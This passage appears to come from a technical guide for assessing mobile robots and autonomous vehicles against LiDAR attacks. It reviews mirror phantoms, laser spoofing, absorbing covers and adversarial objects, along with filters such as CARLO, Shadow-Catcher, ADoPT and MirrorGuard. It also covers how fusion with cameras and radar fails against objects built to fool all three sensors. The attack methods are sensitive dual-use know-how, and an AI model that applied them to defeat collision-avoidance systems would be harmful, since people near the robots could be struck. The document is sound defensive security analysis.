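where γ is the highest value the function can have in the safe region. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, for example, the bound is 93 per cent after 600 steps, or one minute at 10 steps per second. It continues to fall with time, so a claimed probability means little without the duration.

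Zhang and colleagues tested the 2022 design on a simulated delivery drone. The attacker shifted the readings of one of two position sensors by 20 metres, and in a second scenario also added a false obstacle to the LiDAR scan. The system identified the working sensor and removed the false obstacle. The drone avoided all obstacles, while a baseline that relied only on the attacked sensor entered the unsafe area. The baseline was rather weak because it could not detect the fault.

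The design depends on three assumptions that a patch or a busy workplace can break. The first is that the attack affects a sector of about 8 degrees, a limit taken from early laser spoofing. A mirror one metre wide that faces the sensor covers more than that at any distance under about 7 metres. The other two are that the static map is accurate and that at least one position estimate is reliable. The design also fixes the safe region in advance and leaves moving obstacles to future work, so the filter has no rule for avoiding a person who is not on the map. If a surface hides that person, the scan may match the map better than it would with the person visible.

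The same group later replaced the map comparison with a comparison between vehicles. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), each vehicle requests scans from its neighbours and looks for disagreements about which areas are occupied. The method covers false obstacles, removed obstacles and adversarial objects that a detector fails to report. To find adversarial objects, it examines returns above the ground but outside every detected box. This could work well against the shaped objects described earlier, which still produce returns. In CARLA simulations, the method correctly identified each type of attack, and the vehicle reached its target while avoiding an obstacle.

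The 2023 design assumes at most one attack at a time and a map of fixed structures such as walls. Because a laser spoofer can usually target only one sensor, the design also assumes that the false points are absent from the neighbours' scans. A mirror breaks this assumption because the phantom's position does not depend on the sensor. Two robots that look into the same mirror can record the same phantom in the same place and wrongly confirm each other's error. A second robot helps only if it can observe the phantom's apparent position directly.

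*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from the group that tolerates attacks on a robot's sensors more generally, but its tests did not involve LiDAR. The engineers list the sets of sensors that an attacker might control. For each set, the system estimates the robot's position without those sensors, then it looks for a command that is safe under all the estimates. If there is none, it compares the estimates and drops those that conflict with the others. A neural network represents the barrier function, and the mathematical guarantee depends on how thoroughly the training covered the possible states.

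In the simulated mobile robot test, an attacker falsified the readings from one of two satellite positioning receivers. The robot using the method avoided a pedestrian, but a robot whose barrier function was trained without attacks hit the pedestrian. The software had the pedestrian's exact position, so the test doesn't show whether the method works for obstacles that a sensor misses. The method also requires the remaining sensors to determine the robot's state after the system excludes any two of the listed groups. If a LiDAR is the only sensor that detects obstacles, excluding it leaves no measurement of them.

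Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers attacks so extensive that the measurements fit several possible states. Its filter keeps a system with linear dynamics safe whichever of those states is the true one. In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

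*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) addresses attacks on a neural network that estimates the robot's state. Its software calculates every estimate the network could produce if an attacker changed each input value by up to a set amount, then chooses a command that protects the robot across that range. In simulation, an aircraft steering by small camera images left the runway when attacked, but stayed on it when the software was running. Each step took about 0.03 seconds. The guarantee holds only if the changes to the network's input and the estimation error are small, and the robot has a single control input, such as a steering angle. A mirror that moves a return from 2.5 to 6 metres far exceeds the limit on input changes.

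An assessor can check whether any of these guarantees applies by asking the supplier for the largest error the filter allows and comparing it with the errors recorded in the surface trials. If the filter allows 30 centimetres and a mirror shifted the measured position of the nearest surface by 3.5 metres, the guarantee does not cover that mirror, even if its proof is correct.

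## Choose a filter for the point cloud

A controller cannot correct a false distance that exceeds its error bound, so a point-cloud filter is meant to catch false returns before the gate acts on them. It checks returns or detected boxes for signs of an attack. Most published filters target injected laser light, but a mirror phantom may show none of the signs they check for.

A filter that deletes returns can delete those from a real obstacle, so a gate that would have stopped the robot lets it drive on. The assessor therefore needs to know what evidence a filter checks and what it does with returns it flags as suspect.

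### Free space and occlusion

CARLO, the check that Sun and colleagues designed against laser attacks, relies on the fact that laser light does not pass through a car. It divides the box around a detected car into cells with 25-centimetre edges and calculates

f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

A cell is free if a beam crossed it on the way to a more distant return. A real car stops most beams at its near side, so much of the box is unmeasured and f is low. A fake car made of 60 points lets most beams through, so f is high. The f values for real and fake cars did not overlap, even when the boxes were slightly misplaced.

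Tracing the beams takes about 100 milliseconds per car, so CARLO starts with a cheaper ratio:

g = points behind the box / all points in the wedge that the box covers

If 2,000 beams enter the wedge and an attacker fakes 60 points, the other 1,940 beams can return from behind the box, so g is 0.97. If 40 of the 2,000 beams pass through a real car's windows, g is 0.02. CARLO uses g to decide the clear cases and calculates f only for the doubtful ones, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

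On KITTI scans, CARLO reduced the average success rate of the black-box laser attack from around 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. At least 99.5 per cent of the boxes it rejected were fake, and the rest were real cars at least 40 metres away. An adapted attack that tried to shrink the detected box failed.

Sun and colleagues built the same evidence into a detector called SVF (sequential view fusion). A network processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint and gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle, which the detector uses along with the point's position. From that viewpoint, a fake car's points are scattered among background points, and they scored below 0.08 on average, compared with 0.73 for real cars. SVF cut the attack's average success rate to 2.3 per cent, but it requires retraining, and PointPillars' average precision for moderately difficult cars fell from 76.9 to 74.1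 per cent. A gate using SVF could therefore miss a few more obstacles even when nobody is attacking.

CARLO did much worse in an independent test. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on nuScenes, where it raised an alarm in 48.0 per cent of scans with a densely faked car and 47.2 per cent of clean scans, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a fake car. The nuScenes sensor has 32 lasers and KITTI's has 64, which may have made CARLO's thresholds unsuitable. The test also counted errors by scan instead of by box, which magnifies small error rates. A filter that wrongly flags 3 per cent of boxes raises a false alarm in 46 per cent of scans if each scan contains 20 boxes and the errors are independent.

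Mirror phantoms pass this kind of check. Bouferroum and colleagues applied CARLO's test to 191 phantoms from the real mirror recordings, and it flagged none of them when the boxes fitted tightly. The beams ended on a solid surface elsewhere, so the phantom seems to block light as a real car would.

### Missing shadows

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, looked at the space behind each object. In 120 KITTI scans, they found a shadow behind 597 of 607 labelled objects. Shadow-Catcher calculates where the shadow of a detected object should lie and looks for points that should not be there. The expected length is

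l = dh / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the sensor's height. A box half a metre high and 5 metres from a sensor mounted at 1.73 metres should cast a shadow about 2 metres long. The formula fails if the object is taller than the sensor's mounting height, because the shadow then has no end on the floor and the program needs a fixed maximum length. For a robot with a sensor 0.4 metres above the floor, this applies to most obstacles that matter.

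Points near the centre of the shadow, or just behind the object, raise the score more than points at the shadow's edges. This keeps small errors in the calculated outline from causing alarms. In 600 scans with fake cars, pedestrians or cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead, the check caught 94 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent of real objects. With about five objects per scan, as in the KITTI sample, about 30 per cent of scans would contain at least one wrongly flagged object if the errors were independent. Most of these errors arose when a larger object stood behind the one being checked, which is common where people work beside racks. A second classifier can correct some of the errors.

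Shadow-Catcher also gives attackers a new target, since injecting points into a real object's shadow may make the filter reject that object. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 points to fool their second classifier. A passive surface can hardly inject these points, because beams that hit the object never reach the space behind it.

A mirror reproduces an object's shadow along with the object, because the real object also blocks the reflected beams. Bouferroum and colleagues found that the shadow check could not separate mirror phantoms from real cars at any setting they tried. One setting flagged 68 per cent of the phantoms, but also every real car in a simulated comparison at similar distances.

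*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) applies the idea in reverse, searching for shadows first and then locating the obstacle that cast each one. This can reveal a car that a shaped object on the roof hides from a detector, because the car still blocks the beams. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method takes tens of seconds per scene on average. That is too slow for a gate, but an assessor could still use the method to search recordings for missed obstacles.

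### Consistency over time

Real objects move smoothly from scan to scan, while injected points often appear suddenly. 3D-TC2, the filter in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), predicts each object's motion and compares the prediction with the detector's boxes. In tests by Cho and colleagues, it caught 98.6 per cent of densely faked cars but only 56.9 per cent of faked pedestrians when it used PointPillars. It also raised an alarm in 20.7 per cent of clean scans.

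ADoPT compares the points themselves, without using the detector. It estimates how each point moved between earlier scans, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring points moving together. It then shifts the old points to where they should be now, adds the new scan and groups all the points into clusters. A cluster made only of new points is suspect because it has no match in the earlier scans.

Cho and colleagues report that ADoPT caught over 85 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate below 10 per cent, a clear improvement on the other two filters. But at 10 scans per second, a rate just under 10 per cent still means almost one false alarm every second, too many for a gate to stop the robot each time.

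The larger problem for a gate is that a person who steps out from behind a rack also has no history. A filter that deleted every new cluster would remove the robot's first view of the person, just when the robot most needed it.

A fixed mirror phantom has no history in the first scan it appears in, but it then stays in one place like a parked object. Bouferroum and colleagues tried ADoPT's check on the 191 phantoms, and it flagged none of them. They used an idealised motion estimate instead of the full program, so the result applies to ADoPT's principle but not to every detail of it.

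### Empty boxes and unusual brightness

BBValidator, which Kobayashi and colleagues built to counter Shadow Hack, rejects boxes that contain too few points. Before counting, it raises the bottom of each box slightly to exclude ground returns. When the bottom was raised by 5 centimetres, requiring at least eight points per box removed the phantom car from all 111 attacked scans, whereas the minimum had to be 19 without this adjustment.

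The reported 100 per cent defence rate applies to one attack and one detector, and the researchers found the successful settings on the same scans they used to measure it. Even if the 111 scans were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7 per cent.

BBValidator hardly changed PointPillars' average precision on ordinary KITTI scans, keeping it within about 0.01 percentage points of 77.29 per cent. This is reassuring about cars in general, but it is weak evidence about the sparse obstacles that the rule can delete. In a separate test, higher minimum point counts sometimes made the LiDAR detector lose real vehicles. The flat 20-centimetre target used earlier gives a 128-channel sensor about 11 returns at 10 metres and 3 at 20 metres. A minimum of eight would reject the target at 20 metres even if the detector had found it. The rule can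 also conflict with a point-counting gate, because five to seven points are enough to stop a robot under Nav2's default but too few for BBValidator.

Other filters use intensity. As Bouferroum and colleagues describe it, a 2024 method by Park, Cho and colleagues flags a detected object if too many of its returns are bright. It misses mirror phantoms because they are unusually dark. In the real recordings, a score based on brightness ranked a random phantom return as more suspicious than a random other return only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for a score based on darkness.

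Even the darkness score is too weak to use alone. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other returns, it found 59 per cent of the phantom returns. An average scan in these recordings had about 104,800 returns, about 97 of them from the phantom object. If the 5 per cent held for the whole scan, the filter would delete some 5,200 genuine returns to remove 58 false ones. Dark asphalt, shadows and black clothing can also trigger the filter, and they are much more common than mirror attacks.

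ReAL, a learned classifier by Solanki, Beirne and colleagues (2025), detects reflective attacks from range and width measurements. It uses a single-line LiDAR, which is more like the scanner on many indoor robots than a car's roof sensor is. However, Bouferroum and colleagues note that it was tested at short range in a laboratory and does not identify which returns are reflected. It could therefore, at most, alert a gate to a possible attack.

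### Filters that remove adversarial objects

An attacker can mislead a detector by shaping and placing objects that add accurate returns to the point cloud. A defence can try to find and remove those returns before running the detector.

Zhang and colleagues review several attempts in their 2025 paper. The smoothing defence from the AE-Morpher study suppresses the fine detail of specially shaped objects, but it fails against ordinary objects in carefully chosen places and may make real objects harder to detect. An earlier online defence searches suspicious clusters ahead of the vehicle for points whose removal defeats the attack. The search can take several seconds per scan, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 6 metres in three seconds. The defence also assumes that the attacker uses no more objects than necessary.

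Zhang and colleagues' own method replaces the search with a generative model that learns what normal scans look like and identifies the points that adversarial objects added. It runs between the sensor and the detector and requires no prior information about the objects' number, shape or position. They report high detection rates with little delay in simulated and real-world tests, but all the tests used attacks that hide a vehicle.

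Filtering out an adversarial object is dangerous for a robot because the object is itself an obstacle. Deleting the returns from a piece of cardboard beside a parked car may be acceptable if the only goal is to make the detector find the car. But if a box stands in the robot's path, deleting its returns removes a real obstacle from the scan. The filtered scan should therefore go only to the detector, while a gate that counts points or builds an occupancy grid should use the original.

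### Which attacks leave which evidence

The next table compares the checks for the three kinds of phantom. "Inferred" marks entries based on how the attack and the filter work.

| Evidence of a false object | Laser phantom | Mirror phantom | Shadow Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beams pass through it (CARLO) | Yes on KITTI, unreliable on nuScenes | No, 0 of 191 flagged | Not tested |
| It has no proper shadow (Shadow-Catcher) | Yes, within about 10 m | No separation from real cars | No (inferred) |
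| Its points have no history (ADoPT) | Yes | No, 0 of 191 flagged | No, it adds no points (inferred) |
| Its box is almost empty (BBValidator) | No, if it has 60 points (inferred) | Only if it is very small (inferred) | Yes, in 111 of 111 scans |
| Its brightness is unusual | Often too bright | Too dark, but so are many real surfaces | No points to measure (inferred) |
| Its beams cross a flat board (MirrorGuard) | No (inferred) | Yes | No (inferred) |

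None of these checks restores a return that an absorbing surface removed, so a supplier who offers one as general protection against "LiDAR attacks" is claiming too much.

### How MirrorGuard finds a phantom

MirrorGuard, the filter that Bouferroum and colleagues designed against mirrors, uses the geometry of reflection and trains no model. It has four main steps.

The program first looks for a board that could be a mirror. It fits a plane to the ground, sets aside the ground returns and groups the rest into clusters. A candidate board is a flat, nearly upright cluster with at least 80 returns, between 2 and 18 metres from the sensor. For the main checks, it must also be at least three times as bright as other surfaces at a similar distance.

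It then looks for returns that appear behind the board. For a return at position p, the program calculates

λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

where m is a point on the board and n is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The sensor is at the origin. If λ lies between 0 and 1, the beam crossed the board's plane before it reached the place where the return appears. In the earlier example, with the mirror 8 metres away and the phantom at 13 metres, λ is 0.62. The beam must also have crossed the plane within the board's outline. A cluster becomes a suspect if at least half of it appears through the board.

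The third step tests each suspected phantom over several scans. A solid board blocks direct light, so a return from beyond it must have taken another path. The program also compares the suspected phantom's reflectivity with that of other surfaces at a similar distance, since a phantom should be darker. It normally takes at least four observations to confirm a phantom.

Finally, the program extends the confirmed phantom to neighbouring returns at similar distances, restores any whose beams missed the board, and deletes the rest. It holds back suspect returns while it gathers evidence, so it can remove a phantom even from the first scans in which it appeared.

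MirrorGuard is less accurate when some of its tests are left out. When it tested only whether beams crossed the board's outline, 58.4 per cent of the returns it removed were really reflected. Adding the opacity test raised this precision to 90.6 per cent, and the full filter reached 98.3 per cent. Without the darkness tests, the filter found 89.2 per cent of the phantom object's returns instead of 96.3 per cent.

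### From recall to points per scan

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on nine real recordings made with an Ouster OS1-128 at about 8 kilometres per hour. They labelled 21,837 returns from the phantom object in 224 scans. MirrorGuard removed 96.31 per cent of them with a precision of 98.30 per cent.

The filter missed 3.69 per cent of the phantom returns, or about 806 in total and 3.6 per scan. That average is just below Nav2's default trigger of four points. By the same calculation, the number left per scan ranged from 0 to 8.0 across the nine recordings, and in five of them it was more than four. These returns could still stop a robot if they all fell inside its stop zone, so a gate may react to a phantom that the filter has almost completely removed.

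The filter also left part of the phantom in the occupancy grid, where it filled 2.0 cells per scan, down from 9.8 without the filter. Deleting every labelled phantom return by hand would have left 0.7 cells. A clearance check that stops for a single occupied cell would therefore benefit less from the filter than the 96.31 per cent figure suggests.

MirrorGuard took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on a server processor with eight threads, and finished 98.9 per cent of scans within the sensor's 100-millisecond period. With one thread, and without the final release step, the average was 93 milliseconds and only 72.3 per cent of scans finished in time. An assessor should repeat this measurement on the robot's own computer while its other software is running.

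LMNet, the best of five learned filters, reached an average recall of 98.4 per cent and a precision of 97.2 per cent after training on the other recordings from the same site. When the training data left out the mirror angle used in the test, its recall fell to 50.0 per cent. MirrorGuard's recall on those recordings was 96.6 per cent. This is good evidence that MirrorGuard's geometric method generalises better across mirror angles, although all nine recordings came from one site.

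### Braking tests and an attacker who knows the design

Bouferroum and colleagues tested whether the remaining returns still caused a stop by connecting CARLA to Autoware, so that the simulated car braked for what its software detected. Over ten drives at each of two mirror angles, the car stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. It also never stopped when the board was in place with its reflection switched off, which shows that the phantom caused the stops.

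They then added a following car at one angle. It hit the first car in all five attacked drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the five with it. The drives in each group differed only in the software's start-up timing, so they all repeat one scene at one junction. No real vehicle has yet driven with the filter in the loop.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows every threshold and could choose a brighter object to reflect, because the filter relies partly on phantoms being dark. When the phantom's returns in the real recordings were about twice as bright, recall fell to 89.3 per cent, though the simulated car still did not stop in any of ten drives. A version without the darkness tests kept recall at 89.2 per cent on the recordings even with phantoms 100 times brighter, so an operator can trade some recall for protection against this attack.

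Making the board harder to find had a similar effect. When the researchers deleted three quarters of its returns from the recordings, recall was 89.0 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they come from edited data rather than tests with new mirrors. An independent team might find an arrangement the researchers did not consider.

An attacker could also try to make the filter delete a real object by placing a phantom beside it. In simulation, this removed at most 7.2 per cent of a pedestrian's returns and 1.2 per cent of a car's. A pedestrian with 200 returns would keep at least 185, which is enough for most gates. A pedestrian with ten would lose about one on average, which can matter if the count is near the gate's threshold.

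### The limits for a small robot

MirrorGuard is designed to handle phantoms created by a single reflection from a fixed, flat, upright mirror. It is not designed for curved mirrors, swinging mirrors or mirrored sheets on the floor, or for attacks that remove an obstacle from the scan. Its first step sets ground returns aside, so it would probably not remove the reflected road that hid the traffic cone in the Autoware trials.

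The minimum board distance of 2 metres is a particular problem indoors, where robots in corridors often pass closer than that to walls, doors and mirrors. The filter also needs several rows of beams to recognise a flat surface, so it would need a redesign to work on a single-line scanner. It worked well in simulation with 32, 64 and 128 channels, but the only real sensor model tested was the OS1-128.

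The filter also calibrates two thresholds during the first 60 scans of a drive. If it finds no suitable structures in that time, the filter does not start. The assessor should check whether the robot then refuses to move, warns the operator or drives on without the filter.

### What the half-second hold costs

MirrorGuard delays returns in the directions that a suspected mirror covers, which average 4.9 per cent of a scan. It nominally holds them for 0.5 seconds, in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre. In the simulated drives, the full delay was 0.73 seconds, or 1.46 metres of travel, because the filter also waits for another scan and needs time to process it. All other returns arrived after 0.13 seconds, or 0.26 metres.

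The robot in the earlier stopping table needs 3.00 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but it would need 4.46 metres for an obstacle among the delayed returns. If the gate has a range of only 3 metres and keeps the 10-centimetre allowance, the delay lowers the robot's highest safe speed from 1.96 to 1.47 metres per second. That is a reduction of a quarter, compared with a tenth for three-scan confirmation.

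MirrorGuard chooses which returns to delay by their direction, so it can also delay returns from a real obstacle, such as a person who walks between the robot and a suspected mirror. A simple way to reduce this risk would be to release every return from in front of the mirror immediately, since a phantom never appears closer than the mirror that causes it. Bouferroum and colleagues did not test this change.

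Another option is to omit the hold, which would lower recall on the real recordings from 96.31 to 94.92 per cent and leave about 5.0 phantom returns per scan instead of 3.6. The hold removes 1.4 more phantom returns per scan but uses up 1 metre of travel. That may be worthwhile for a car with a long view of the junction, but probably not for a small robot with 3 metres of range.

### Delete the suspect or slow down

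A gate needs a filter that preserves obstacles, but filter studies usually report the percentage of genuine returns that survive. A high percentage cannot rule out the loss of a whole obstacle. MirrorGuard left 99.99 per cent of genuine returns untouched and lost about two per scan. In a scan with 104,800 returns, however, a loss of 0.01 per cent would be about ten returns, roughly what a 20-centimetre target produces at 10 metres.

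MirrorGuard mostly keeps returns from real objects. In two public city recordings without an attack, it removed none of the 64,006 returns from objects on the driven path, but it removed returns from dark real objects away from the path on three occasions. On the mirror recordings, the CenterPoint detector found 3,296 real objects before filtering and 3,275 of them afterwards. That is a loss of only 0.6 per cent, but even one of the 21 lost objects would matter for a gate if it was in the robot's path.

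A safer design keeps suspect returns and flags them. The gate can then slow the robot for a flagged object and stop it for any return inside the stop zone, flagged or not. The robot loses some time if the flagged object is a phantom, but it still stops if the object is real. With the brakes in the earlier table, it needs only 0.38 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second. The lower speed also gives another sensor, such as a thermal camera, time to check the object.

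Reflection geometry supports this arrangement. If a rectangular stop zone starts at the sensor, a mirror phantom can appear in it only when part of the mirror is also inside. Deleting flagged returns there therefore gains nothing and could hide a person. A mirror beside the route would slow the robot without stranding it, at least when the beam reflects only once.

A robot that slows from 2 metres per second to 0.5 takes 10 seconds instead of 2.5 to cover 5 metres. If it passes the same mirror 200 times a day, it loses 25 minutes a day, not counting braking and acceleration. An attacker could cause this delay on purpose. Staff could cover or remove a mirror that repeatedly triggers the flag, which also removes the cause of the problem.

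Deletion is easier to justify on a road, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Even there, the software could delete suspect points for route planning but give the original scan to a short-range emergency brake. The brake would still stop for nearby phantoms, but the filter could not remove a real obstacle from its input.

The same separation protects the robot when the filter fails. If the gate gets its data only from the filter and the filter crashes, Nav2's monitor by default stops the robot only after two seconds without a new scan. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 metres before it begins to brake. A gate that also receives the original scan directly can still react to obstacles during those two seconds.

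## Decide what a second sensor adds

If a surface removes an obstacle's LiDAR returns, a gate cannot react to that obstacle even when it receives the original scan. A second sensor may detect the obstacle, but only if the surface affects that sensor differently. Many researchers have recommended fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a defence against LiDAR attacks, but others have since fooled two or even three kinds of sensor with one object. An assessor therefore needs to know what the added sensor measures and how the robot uses its output.

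### What each sensor could reveal

The next table lists the main candidates. "Inferred" marks entries based on how the sensor works.

| Sensor | What it could reveal, and why | Where it fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | An obstacle under an infrared-absorbing cover, because it uses visible light | Silvered mirrors, darkness, printed patches | Patch attacks measured, benefit inferred |
| Thermal camera | A person the LiDAR misses, because the body gives off heat | Obstacles at room temperature, people behind a board | Proposed against mirrors, details inferred |
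| Radar | An obstacle under dark cloth, because radio waves pass through thin fabric | Tilted metal, silvered mirrors, small plastic objects | Failure with metal measured on a car, rest inferred |
| Ultrasound | Glass or a mirror at close range, because both reflect sound | Tilted panes, soft foam, longer distances | Inferred |
| Contact bumper | Any solid object it touches, because it reacts to pressure | Responds only after contact, misses objects above or below it | Inferred |
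| Multi-return LiDAR | Glass that gives a weak first return | Mirrors and absorbers that give no return of their own | Extra returns from glass measured, use in a gate inferred |
| Frequency-modulated LiDAR | A swinging mirror, because it measures speed | Fixed mirrors, absorbers | Inferred |

Silvered mirrors could make LiDAR, cameras and radar all record the same phantom or miss the same obstacle. They also reflect visible light, so a camera beside the LiDAR records the reflected car in the same direction, and a stereo camera would place it at about the same distance. The silver coating conducts electricity, so it reflects radar too.

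Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal imaging as a possible defence. Ordinary glass blocks the long infrared wavelengths that a thermal camera detects, so a glass mirror should look mostly like a pane at room temperature. Bare polished metal reflects those wavelengths and could show a warm phantom. An object without a warm spot isn't necessarily false, since a real pallet or cold car has none either. A thermal camera can give the robot an extra reason to stop for a person, but it should not cancel a stop.

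Ultrasound works best at close range. A smooth pane sends a strong echo back only from the point where it squarely faces the sensor. If the centre of the pane is at distance D and the pane is turned by an angle θ, that point lies D sin θ from the centre. At 10 degrees, that is 35 centimetres from 2 metres away and 9 centimetres from half a metre away. A mirror 60 centimetres wide extends only 30 centimetres either side of its centre, so it could give almost no echo at 2 metres and a strong one at half a metre. With the brakes and reaction times in the earlier stopping table, a robot can stop within half a metre only if it is travelling at about 0.6 metres per second or slower.

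A robot that relies on a bumper must move even more slowly. If the bumper can compress by 10 centimetres, the robot can stop within that distance from about 0.3 metres per second, assuming the same brakes and a response time of 0.2 seconds.

A frequency-modulated LiDAR sends a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls, and compares the returning light with the outgoing light. It can reject light from other lasers and measure how fast a surface approaches. A patch returns the sensor's own light, so the sensor accepts it. Measuring speed does not expose a fixed mirror, because its phantom stands still, but it can expose a swinging one. A phantom that moves 17 centimetres between scans, at 10 scans per second, is moving at 1.7 metres per second, and the sensor measures the part of that speed along its beam. Localisation software could then ignore the moving points.

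### Stop for either sensor or only for both

The robot can stop if either sensor reports an obstacle, or only if both do. Suppose the sensors miss an obstacle with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and wrongly report one on a clear route with probabilities f₁ and f₂. If their errors are independent, the rates are:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | m₁m₂ | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
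| Both sensors | 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) | f₁f₂ |

In an invented example, the LiDAR misses 2 per cent of obstacles and the second sensor misses 5 per cent. On clear routes, the LiDAR causes a false stop in 1 per cent of passes and the second sensor in 3 per cent.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| LiDAR alone | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Either sensor | 0.1% | 3.97% |
| Both sensors | 6.9% | 0.03% |

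Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle makes the robot miss more than three times as many obstacles as it would with the LiDAR alone. It also makes an attack easier, because hiding an obstacle from one sensor is enough. A mirror that hides an obstacle from only the LiDAR would succeed even if the second sensor worked perfectly.

Under the "either" rule, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to cause a false stop. Adding a camera therefore gives the attacker another way to cause false stops. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a 2025 paper on road-surface posters, describes printed patterns that make camera detectors report objects that aren't there.

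The second sensor can remove a false stop only if it can overrule the LiDAR. For example, a camera that detects an empty road could correct the phantom car from Shadow Hack, but it could also cancel a stop for a real obstacle. For a slow robot, the "either" rule is usually better inside the stop zone. Farther away, a detection from one sensor could slow the robot while both collect more data.

### How a shared cause changes the result

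The 0.1 per cent figure is correct only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 obstacles carry a surface that affects both sensors, and that each sensor misses 90 of these while its overall miss rate stays the same, at 2 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the other.

| | Obstacles | LiDAR misses | Second sensor misses | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the surface | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
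| Without it | 9,900 | 110 | 410 | About 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 500 | About 86 |

The "either" rule now misses about 86 obstacles instead of the expected 10. An assessor cannot detect this difference from the two overall rates alone, so the earlier test for linked failures counts joint failures separately for each condition. An attacker who puts the surface on every obstacle raises the joint miss rate to 81 per cent.

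The "both" rule is also weaker when one thing can cause a false detection in both sensors. If a mirror creates the same phantom obstacle in the LiDAR and camera data, the robot stops.

### One object against camera and LiDAR

Advocates of fusion as a defence assumed that at least one sensor would escape the attack. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with a program called MSF-ADV. The program starts with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and uses the kind of optimisation described earlier to alter its shape against a camera detector and a LiDAR detector together. One change in shape can affect both detectors because it moves LiDAR points and alters pixels in the camera image.

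The researchers tested three kinds of object in 100 recorded street scenes each, with four combinations of detectors from Apollo and Autoware. An attack counted as successful only if the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed the object, so a successful attack would also defeat the "either" rule applied to those detectors. The attack succeeded in every scene with the cone and the bench, and in 91 to 97 per cent of scenes with a child-sized toy car. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes, so the optimisation caused most of the effect.

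These rates of over 90 per cent come from objects that a program inserted into recorded data. The physical tests were smaller. One used a real vehicle and tested only the LiDAR detector, which found a full-size printed cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box in 84 of 99. To test both sensors, the researchers printed a cone at about one seventh of full size, placed it on a model road and recorded it with a phone camera and a VLP-16. They then scaled up the LiDAR points to match a real road. Both detectors missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one detected the plain cone at 19.

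In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs at 30 kilometres per hour and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. Together, the results are strong evidence that two sensors are not enough by themselves. The success rates are historical because the detectors tested were current in 2021 or earlier.

The defences that Cao and colleagues tried helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the cone's success rate from 100 to 66 per cent, and retraining one camera detector on adversarial objects reduced the bench's success rate to 69 per cent. They suggested adding radar but did not test it.

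The cone still reflects the laser, as LiDAR-Adv's printed object does, so a gate that counts points should stop for it. The trials did not test this.

### Boards that also hide a car from radar

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to radar. They covered pieces of cardboard with metal foil and a coloured pattern. The pattern misleads the camera detector, and the boards' position misleads the LiDAR detector. The foil blocks part of the radar's view of the car and reflects the radio waves away. The car's echo can then fall below the radar's detection threshold, which engineers cannot set very low without causing false alarms.

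Two drones held small boards near a parked car while a test vehicle approached from 30 to 5 metres. The researchers counted the car as detected if any of the three sensors found it.

| | LiDAR misses | Camera misses | Radar misses | All three miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without boards, 343 frames | 3% | 1% | 0% | Not given |
| With boards, 351 frames | 96% | 93% | 100% | 90% |

If the misses with the boards in place were independent, all three sensors would miss the car in 89 per cent of frames (0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00), almost exactly the measured rate. The boards made each sensor fail nearly all the time, which is enough to explain the joint misses even if the sensors failed independently. The low miss rates without the boards did not predict this.

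The attack was less effective close to the car. At least one sensor detected the car in 24 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and in none beyond 15 metres. The vehicle's approach ended at 5 metres, so the result is weak evidence about an indoor robot's last 2 metres. When Zhu and colleagues fed the detections into Apollo's planning software, the simulated vehicle hit the car. They explain that trackers may dismiss a few scattered detections as false alarms. A gate that stops for a single detection might have avoided the collision.

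The attack also works without drones. When the boards were disguised as advertising on the car itself, the LiDAR missed the car in 94 per cent of 138 frames, the camera in 99 per cent and the radar in all of them.

Such attacks remain a small part of the research. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on driverless cars, covers 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven examined fused systems, and some of those attacked just one sensor. Only 15 included real-world tests. The review also found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence against a new attack without testing whether it works. It covers only road vehicles, so its findings may not hold for robots.

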